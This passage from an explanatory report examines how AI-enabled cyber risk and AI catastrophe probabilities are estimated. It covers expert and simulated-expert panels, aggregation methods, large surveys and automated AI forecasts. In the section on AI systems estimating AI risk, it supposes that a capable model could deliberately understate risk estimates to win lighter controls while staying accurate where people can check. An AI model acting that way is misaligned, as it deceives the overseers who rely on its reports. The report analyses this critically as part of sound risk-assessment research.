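4. Choose key risk indicators, in this case the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench.
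5. Ask experts how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI system with a given benchmark result.
6. Combine the answers into a range of estimates for yearly damage.

The first step narrowed about 560 possible combinations to nine scenarios. The attacker levels in the table follow RAND's scale, from hobbyists (1) to the most capable states (5). The last column shows the direction of the final result for the best AI of late 2025.

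| Scenario | Attacker level | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | 1 | Higher |
| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Higher |
| Theft and sale of passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Flooding a company's servers with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
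| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The team divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or gaining administrator rights. Each step in the models either succeeds or fails. This is a simplification, because an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts as having succeeded, even though the traces make later steps harder.

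The baseline figures mostly describe a period before many criminals used AI. When specialists reviewed the baseline models, the team usually accepted their corrections.

Murray and colleagues tested whether such a review catches mistakes. They gave one reviewer a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three.

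| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Too high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Murray and colleagues had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, so he was probably more suspicious than usual. The errors were also large, between 20 and 65 percentage points. The published record gives his comments on the three false values but not on the nine genuine ones, so it doesn't show how often he objected to figures the team believed. A reviewer who starts from a finished model may also change it too little. The team suggests that several experts could build baseline models separately and then compare them, though this would take more resources.

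### The question put to the experts

For each factor, the experts considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the factor's value if attackers had full access to an AI system that could solve that task but none harder. "Solve" means succeeding more than nine times in ten. Murray and colleagues told the experts to consider what else such a system could probably do, not only the skills in the task itself.

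The answers to this question remain usable when a new AI system comes out, because analysts can look up the system's benchmark result and read off the corresponding risk without consulting the experts again. The experts can also give estimates for systems that nobody has built yet, which a trial cannot do.

However, the tasks often match the factor poorly. The team considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and found none suitable for measuring how well AI deceives people, so they had to use hacking puzzles as the indicator even for steps such as negotiating a ransom.

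The question also assumes that AI systems master tasks in order of difficulty, which they do not. The team used AI to help rank 47 BountyBench flaws from easiest to hardest. The best system with published results had detected five of them, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the system as able to detect the 14 easiest flaws. It had detected only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The team acknowledges that the procedure is imperfect, and an expert who knew which flaws the system had detected might well have given a different estimate.

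### Estimating, discussing and revising

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In its classic form, experts answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers until they converge. SaferAI used a variant called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, then answer alone again. They do not have to agree or even change their minds.

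For every estimate, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The protocol's designers recommend this format because people asked directly for, say, a 90 per cent range tend to make it too narrow.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part assessed one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which meant about 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a written explanation. Murray and colleagues say a single model can take up to a month of part-time work. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a well-funded example, a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, that used several hundred experts over several years.

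Superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion between the two rounds. Much of it concerned how criminals behave:

- **Number of attackers.** Ransomware gangs often supply their software to partners, and some experts thought the hard part was being accepted as one. The LockBit gang, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, published ransomware. The reply was that victims take a threat less seriously when they have never heard of the group.
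- **Attempts per attacker.** AI could automate finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them, which takes most of the time. But a gang might not want to carry out many more attacks if that attracted attention.
- **Moving through the network.** A fairly weak AI system could help an intruder deceive staff, while only a strong one could help exploit technical flaws. Experts found it hard to combine the two routes in one number.
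- **Getting paid.** Some experts doubted that an AI system that was good at hacking would also be good at negotiating. They argued that skills used to improve together, but that newer training methods improve mathematics and programming more than writing.

Better benchmarks would help with the last two disagreements but would do little for the first two, which depend on trust among criminals and fear of the police. Records of how new gangs form and how many attacks they attempt would probably help more with those.

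### How the experts differed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the loss, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark task got harder. This is partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100 per cent. A 60 per cent chance of success can rise by two-thirds at most, while the number of attackers could rise tenfold. But some of the disagreement seems to reflect real uncertainty about how very capable AI would affect the criminal economy.

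The team also checked whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to doubt it, and so might give a wider range. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that the widest ranges always went with the most unusual estimates.

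Some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly, while others hardly adjusted them at all. This suggests that narrow ranges from different experts may not mean the same thing. It doesn't test accuracy, because the group could be wrong and a confident outlier right.

There were also signs of mistakes or fatigue. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability on one factor. Each expert had to produce 50 estimates twice, so such lapses are hardly surprising, but in a panel of nine each expert has a lot of influence on the result.

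### Turning estimates into a range of damage

A best guess is usually an expert's idea of the most likely value, which can be well below the average. Suppose an expert thinks a gang will most likely make 20 attempts a year, but that the number could be as low as 10 or as high as 60. For quantities like this, the team uses a PERT distribution, a smooth curve between a lowest and a highest value. Its mean is:

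**Mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

Here the mean is (10 + 80 + 60) / 6 = 25. It is higher than the best guess of 20 because the number could turn out far above 20 but only a little below it. The difference matters when the model multiplies factors. For two independent factors with these same values, multiplying the best guesses gives 400, while multiplying the means gives 625.

The example treats 10 and 60 as absolute limits. In the study, an expert might be only 80 per cent sure of the range, so a program searches for wider limits that leave about 20 per cent of the probability outside the expert's range. For probabilities, the team fits a beta distribution, which can take many shapes but only covers values between 0 and 1.

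Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. The program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to estimate yearly damage. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution.

Using one expert at a time keeps each expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 100 successful attacks a year at $1 million each, and another expects 300 at $3 million each. Their totals are $100 million and $900 million, which average $500 million. If the program instead chose an expert at random separately for the number of attacks and for the damage per attack, half the draws would give $300 million, a total neither expert expects, and the average would fall to $400 million.

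The drawback is that a single expert can dominate the average. If eight experts expected $100 million of damage and the ninth expected $10 billion, the mean would be $1.2 billion, twelve times what eight of the nine expected. Something like this seems to have happened in the human panel's results, where a minority of very high draws pulled the mean above the 75th percentile. A reader who saw only the mean would be misled about what most of the experts thought.

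### Dividing the uplift among the factors

Once the model had produced a total, the team used Shapley values on a logarithmic scale to find which factor AI changed most. The factors multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio by which it grew. The order in which the analyst introduces the factors doesn't affect the result.

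The invented ransomware case at the start of the report, in which AI raised the damage from $20 million to $60 million, shows how this works.

| Factor | Growth with AI | Natural logarithm | Share of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | × 1.25 | 0.223 | 20% |
| Attempts per group | × 1.6 | 0.470 | 43% |
| Chance of success | × 1.2 | 0.182 | 17% |
| Damage per success | × 1.25 | 0.223 | 20% |
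| Total | × 3 | 1.099 | 100% |

If a factor falls, its logarithm is negative, so the team divides each contribution by the sum of their absolute values. If one factor doubled and another halved, their shares would be 50 and −50 per cent, and the total risk would not have changed. The shares also don't show how large the uplift was, since they could be the same in a scenario where risk rose by 5 per cent as in one where it tripled.

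### What the models found

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still for a system that could reliably complete every task in both benchmarks. The estimated risk from phishing by amateurs rose most from the baseline, because AI already helps to write personalised emails and collect information about victims. The team otherwise found no clear link between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them.

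No single factor explained the uplift across the scenarios. With late-2025 AI, the chance of a successful attack rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage. The number of attacks grew most in phishing and data theft, which is why the total risk from data theft still increased. The number of attempts per attacker was not the biggest cause of change in any scenario.

The evidence that AI lets attackers move on to bigger victims was mixed. In the ransomware models, AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms but barely increased the number attacking large ones. In the sabotage models, the number of attackers grew faster for large targets than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks on large targets grew more slowly.

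The team also found that all four factors contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree, so no single experiment would make the estimates much more precise.

These findings depend heavily on who supplied the estimates. The human panel worked on only one scenario, and a language model estimated AI's effect in the other eight.

### Simulated experts

A simulated expert is a language model prompted to give estimates in the role of an expert. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five detailed profiles, including one of a specialist who leads authorised break-ins to test companies' defences. They prompted the model to analyse the benchmark task, set plausible limits, weigh the arguments, criticise its first answer and give a final one, in that order. A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so the team used only one round. A human specialist then checked all the results for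 implausible values.

Because the ransomware scenario for small firms had both kinds of panel, the team could compare them.

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Nine specialists | Five profiles of one language model |
| Rounds | Two | One |
| Spread of opinion | Wider | Narrower |
| Total risk as benchmark tasks get harder | Always rises | Sometimes falls |
| Uncertainty as AI becomes more capable | Grows | No clear pattern |

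The simulated probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. The simulated quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower than the human ones. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated estimate.

A gap of that size can arise without a large disagreement about any one factor, because the model multiplies attackers, attempts and damage together. If the simulated estimate is 54 per cent lower for each, the product is about a tenth of the human figure. Good agreement on probabilities is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds, because people also agree with each other on that part of the model.

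Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. The simulated estimates resembled those of the more cautious human experts, and a few extreme answers may have made the human average too high. But the simulated experts sometimes estimated that an AI system would be less useful to an attacker if it could solve a harder task, which is inconsistent with the assumption that such a system can solve all the easier tasks too. They may have reacted to how relevant each task looked, or their judgement of its difficulty may have been more accurate than the official ranking. The human experts saw all the tasks side by side, which probably encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers.

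### Why AI appeared to reduce risk in two scenarios

The two scenarios with falling risk were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would slow down skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. This is plausible, since an elite hacking unit may gain little from a tool that makes mistakes. However, in their published prompts, Murray and colleagues told the model simulating the experts to allow for AI errors that take time to fix or go unnoticed, and that it had been overconfident in the past. Some of the caution may therefore have come from the instructions.

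The second reason is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the best guess stays the same. Take the earlier baseline of 10, 20 and 60 attempts, with a mean of 25. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference might keep the best guess of 20 but give a range of 15 to 25. The mean is then (15 + 80 + 25) / 6 = 20, a fall of 20 per cent. If all three quantities fell by 20 per cent, the estimated damage would fall by almost half.

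The result is therefore poor evidence that AI protects against espionage. The same effect also reduced individual factors in three other scenarios, where increases in other factors outweighed it. Those totals are probably too low as well, which makes it risky to compare the scenarios. One simple fix would be to ask experts how much a factor changes from the baseline and apply the answer to the whole baseline curve, so that an answer of "no change" would leave the mean where it was.

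### Testing simulated experts in 2026

In a follow-up to the cyber study, which Fritz co-wrote, Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They took published results from three hacking benchmarks, hid one AI system's score at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores.

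The predictions depended on knowing the names of the AI systems and benchmarks. When Lorenz and Fritz hid these names, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from knowing which AI system was which. The panels were unlikely to be recalling the answers, because two of the three benchmarks came out after both models' training cut-offs.

The stated ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat these ranges as confidence intervals, but a risk model like SaferAI's has to turn ranges into probability distributions. Ranges that are too narrow make extreme losses look less likely than they are and can also lower the estimated average loss.

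Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with simulated panels. The panels agreed with the human experts on most factors and differed most on open-ended counts, as in the original. Lorenz and Fritz read the explanations and traced one consistent gap to a question that was unclear about what the experts should take as given. After they clarified the question, the estimates became consistent. At least some of the disagreement between people and language models may therefore come from unclear questions.

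As this shows, the main practical advantage of simulated panels is that analysts can rerun them. A typical three-round study with people takes three to four months, and there is seldom money to repeat it just to fix a badly worded question. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated an earlier study of sea-level rise and updated it with observations that its experts had never seen. But an analyst who already knows the human panel's answer could keep rewording a question until the simulated panel gave the same one, which would make the agreement meaningless.

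Predicting a benchmark score is also easier than estimating a real-world quantity, such as how many more criminals would take up ransomware if AI became twice as capable. For a benchmark, the panel sees how similar AI systems performed on the same test and has to place one more system among them. It has no comparable list of past cases for the number of criminals. The tests support using simulated experts to interpret benchmark results, but they provide little evidence of how well those experts can estimate the most uncertain quantities in the cyber models.

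### AI systems estimating the risk from AI

Jackson and colleagues raise the objection that this procedure is circular, because the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system that creates it. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench defined "current AI", and the same model then estimated how much current AI would help criminals.

One worry is shared ignorance, because language models learn from published text, which covers some kinds of crime much better than others. Jackson and colleagues cite Selby and colleagues, who found that models' estimates favoured well-documented settings and varied from one model to another. If five profiles come from one model, they probably share its blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The narrow spread of opinion in the cyber study is consistent with shared blind spots, but it could also reflect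 real agreement.

The other worry is that a capable system might deliberately give misleading answers. If it recognised a risk assessment, and lighter controls would serve its goals, it could make its estimates slightly too low. The simulated estimates were lower than the human ones, but the cautious prompts, the narrow ranges and the ambiguous question offer more ordinary explanations. Nothing in the cyber study or the follow-up suggests deception. The tests on benchmark scores would be a poor way to detect it, though, because a deceptive system would have good reason to be accurate where people could check.

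There is some evidence against the stronger forms of the objection. In the tests by Lorenz and Fritz, four models from different developers performed about equally well, so the results do not depend on one company's system. Human experts are not independent of the subject either. Many work for firms that sell AI or protection against it, and they read many of the same reports that language models learn from.

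The circularity seems a good reason to limit the use of simulated experts, but not to reject them. Analysts could simulate experts with a model from a different developer than that of the model under assessment, and keep human experts for the few quantities that affect the total most. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining automated estimates with human oversight. They add that policymakers may distrust a language model's estimate even when it is as accurate as a person's, which matters if the estimate is meant to justify restricting a product.

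### How far to trust the numbers

The human estimates also have weaknesses. The nine experts were a convenience sample, made up of people who were available and willing. Specialists who spend weeks on a study of AI risk may be more worried about AI, or more interested in it, than the 34 who did not take part. A second panel of nine could easily produce a very different average, because one expert with extreme estimates can change it so much.

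The models also underweight rare disasters, which the experts had to account for mentally when they estimated averages. Suppose most attacks cost $1 million but one in a thousand costs $10 billion. The average is then about $11 million, and an expert who pictures a typical attack will estimate far too low.

Other simplifications push the estimates up. The models assume that every attacker uses AI with unrestricted access and that defenders do not respond. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from using the AI system, the uplift would be roughly half as large. The team left out safeguards because determined attackers could usually get around them at the time, and it left out better defences because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions may have been reasonable for a one-year estimate in 2025, but they need checking each time somebody uses the models.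 There is no reason to think the upward and downward errors cancel out.

A simpler method would be to describe an AI system to the experts and ask them directly how much damage it would add each year. They could account for better defences, or for the extra criminals a profitable crime attracts, but their answers would not show which factor they disagreed about. The study used only the detailed questions, so it cannot show which method is more accurate.

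The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but suggests that the models can still help with relative judgements, such as which defences to improve first. The advice about the numbers is sound, but the relative judgements need some caution too. Most comparisons between scenarios rest on simulated estimates, and the problem with narrow ranges affected some scenarios more than others. Comparisons within the one scenario that people assessed are more reliable.

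One of the models for organised criminal groups makes a prediction specific enough for outsiders to test. Murray and colleagues report that it predicts many more double-extortion attacks per group, in which criminals both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them, once AI can complete all of BountyBench. They expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice in their own data. If it doesn't appear, the model is probably wrong about attackers' behaviour or their access to AI. The cause of any increase will be harder to establish, because AI and criminal tactics are both changing quickly. Murray and colleagues therefore want to publish predictions for controlled trials before the trials begin, which would give a cleaner test of individual steps.

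## Large panels and automated forecasts: why estimates of catastrophe differ so much

In the cyber models, experts estimate one step of an attack at a time. Experts on large panels instead estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe directly, so one survey can cover many kinds of harm, including job losses and environmental damage, which step-by-step models leave out. But the estimates vary enormously. Of two expert panels surveyed less than a year apart, one put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at up to 21.5 per cent for a single kind of AI risk, while the other put it at 0.3 per cent for all AI risks together.

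### The 272-expert study

The higher figure comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and surveyed them in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Some were invited, and others volunteered through a public form. In total, 214 participants completed all three rounds.

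The study covers 24 risk domains, drawn from a review of 74 earlier lists of AI risks. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the domains they knew, so the number of answers per domain varies from 34 to 163. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech has put online, covers ten kinds of harm, including these three:

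| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
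| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Experts had to choose the highest level that applied, so one kind of harm is enough to make an outcome catastrophic. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the top financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion. Some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left a gap in the financial scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

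If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. They then repeated the exercise on the assumption that organisations and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These are the five domains with the highest expected severity:

| Domain | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
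|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, which is much less than the uncertainty about the world. With mitigations, five domains stayed above 10 per cent, including environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). No domain fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

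The format may have pushed these figures up. An expert with no view who spread the points evenly would give 20 to every level, including catastrophe, and the highest average for any domain is 21.5. People who divide a total among labelled boxes tend to put something in each, which might explain why even the mildest domains received a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The survey covers the slow, diffuse harms that the risk equation handles badly, but only by leaving out the causal chain. Two experts who both gave unemployment 11 points may have had quite different disasters in mind, and the score doesn't show where anyone could intervene to stop either one.

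### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth survey, from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or more than 800 million people, are dead by the end. The Institute also asked for estimates under slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The figures that assume no scenario come from the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

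| Experts' estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel mostly forecasts much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, who warn that superintelligence is close. If those leaders are right, the bottom row of the table is the relevant one.

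Answers to questions about scenarios are easy to misinterpret. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out in a comment that an earlier survey had asked members what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for reality. Their answers are not the probabilities that the scenarios will come true, and the Institute agreed to correct how it had reported the results.

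### Where the gap comes from

The highest figure in the MIT study is about 70 times the Institute's estimate for 2030. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions, because the Institute's experts gave a far higher figure for a smaller disaster. Their median estimate was a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They gave a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16 per cent by 2031, about fifty times their estimate for a catastrophe under the larger definition. This overstates the effect of moving to the MIT definition, since 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. However, the MIT scale also includes intangible harms, which the Institute's question leaves out.

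Press coverage has blurred the definition of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20 per cent chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". On the MIT scale, a $100 billion loss that killed nobody would also count as a catastrophe. The scale treats a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as equivalent, which works out at $100,000 a death, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach.

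Experts may also have disagreed about whether to add up losses over time. The MIT question is about how likely a level of harm is over five years, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single event. Under slow AI progress, the Institute's experts expect Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. If losses don't fall from one year to the next, the total for 2026 to 2030 exceeds $150 billion. An expert who added up AI's share of losses like these could think a "catastrophe" from fraud quite likely, while one who imagined a single enormous fraud would think it very unlikely.

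Another part of the gap comes from the choice of average. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Institute reports medians. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives both for a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The mean was 16.2 per cent and the median 5 per cent. If the MIT answers are equally skewed, their median for dangerous capabilities would be around 7 per cent. The larger event would then have a lower estimate than the Institute's 16 per cent for the smaller one, as it should, and the two panels might hardly disagree.

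The number of domains should have the opposite effect, because the Institute asked about all AI-caused catastrophes together, and its figure ought to be higher than one for a single domain. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of a catastrophe in at least one domain, and warn against inferring it. If 18 domains each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But the domains overlap. A single disaster involving an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. We can conclude from the means only that the combined figure is at least 21.5 per cent. Rating domains one at a time may also inflate each estimate, especially when specialists rate only the dangers they work on.

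The effect of panel selection is harder to isolate. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, directly or through other participants, but only 163 completed the survey, and the researchers accept that those who respond may be unusually worried. The panel members were specialists in AI risk, who may know the subject well without being good at assigning probabilities. For the Institute's smaller disaster, though, superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts, 70 per cent against 62. For human extinction, experts give the higher figure, and Kauk cites an earlier tournament in which domain experts and superforecasters differed by roughly a factor of ten. Selection therefore seems to matter most for the most extreme outcomes.

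Some people disagree profoundly even when they answer the same question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. These estimates differ more than 160-fold, although both groups used the same definition and deadline. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be between two typical experts. But disagreement is common within ordinary panels too. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

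Definitions explain most of the gap between the two headline figures, and comparing means with medians may explain much of the rest. Most of the real disagreement is within each panel, where a single average hides it.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

In July 2025 the Institute published a narrower study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which avoids some of these problems by fixing the event, the year and the conditions. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the Institute's summary memo, both groups estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that chance would change with more capable AI and with various safeguards.

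| Condition | Median expert's annual estimate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI reaches several capability levels, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Same capabilities, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

On these figures, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase. These estimates are much more useful to a government than a single probability of doom, because they identify a capability to watch for and a policy to adopt. An annual risk of 1.5 per cent comes to about 7 per cent over five years, well below the 21 per cent that the MIT panel gave for weapons and cyberattacks. But the MIT domain is broader, since it includes cyberattacks and purely financial losses.

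Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests that accompanied the study suggested that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The higher estimate was conditional on AI reaching that level, so read literally, it already applied when the study came out, except where safeguards were in place. However, the estimate depends on an unmeasured link between performance on a troubleshooting test and real epidemics. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI systems of the same generation did not clearly improve how often novices finished the core tasks. The experts may therefore have underestimated how soon AI would gain these capabilities and assumed too readily that the capabilities would lead to attacks.

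### Forecasts by AI models

Surveying a human panel takes weeks, and its members tire. In September 2026 the Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which gets forecasts from AI models instead. *AIRO* (2026) describes a weekly procedure in which each model runs its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

The Institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Institute publishes the median of the four models' forecasts. For the main forecasts, a catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

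| Forecast on 10 September 2026 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The models' forecasts are close to the human experts' for 2030 but about three times as high for 2050. They also vary widely. According to the Institute, forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ran from 1.5 per cent for Opus 5, which is below the human median, to 7.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. With only four models, replacing one can therefore shift the median enough to be mistaken for a change in the risk itself. If a new model that also forecast 1.5 per cent replaced one of the two middle models, the median would fall from 6 per cent to between 3 and 4.5 per cent.

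The outlook also covers smaller disasters, defined by financial damage as well as deaths. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages, which equates one death with $2.2 million, 22 times the rate implied by the MIT scale. Comparisons between the two therefore depend on whether an event qualifies by deaths or by damages.

In the outlook's conditional forecasts, each model predicts the top score on the capabilities index in six months, then estimates how the risk would change if the score turned out higher or lower. The median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure to about 0.67 per cent. This increase may partly reflect other things that tend to come with faster progress, such as intense competition,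 so it is not an estimate of the risk from the extra capability alone. The Institute has also begun to publish forecasts conditional on policies, and the same caution applies to them.

It is unclear how much the models add to what people have already written. Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, while the same range for AI researchers was 0 to 70 per cent. More reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates. Kauk concludes that the models probably echo published polls and other human writing, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The Institute's models can look up such material as they work, so the agreement between their forecasts for 2030 and those of human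 experts is weak evidence that either is right.

### What accuracy on ordinary questions implies

The Institute bases its case for trusting the models on how well they forecast questions that have since resolved. In July 2026 it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the models had probably caught up with superforecasters on its own benchmark. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices.

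Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compares today's models with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment is a commercial forecasting firm with an obvious interest in the answer. A live contest, however, gave a result similar to the Institute's. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The best AI systems seem to be about as good as skilled people on ordinary questions.

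ForecastBench scores may overstate how much of the entrants' skill is independent judgement. For market questions, the benchmark gives entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 entrants reliably beat that price after allowing for the number of tests, and 442 did worse. A forecaster can score well by staying close to the price, but no comparable price exists for a catastrophe in 2050.

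Errors in very low forecasts also have almost no effect on the score. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5 per cent scores 0.0025 and one of 0.5 per cent scores 0.000025, so a tenfold difference in the estimate hardly changes the score. On an ordinary question where the event does happen, forecasting 60 per cent instead of 70 worsens the score by 0.07, nearly thirty times as much. A model could therefore match the best human forecasters on ForecastBench and still be wrong about rare events by a factor of ten.

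Good performance on ordinary questions shows that a forecaster can find evidence, weigh it and avoid gross overconfidence. Judging rare risks also requires these skills, so there is some reason to prefer a proven forecaster's estimate over an unproven one's. But performance on ordinary questions does not show how far either estimate might be from the truth.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

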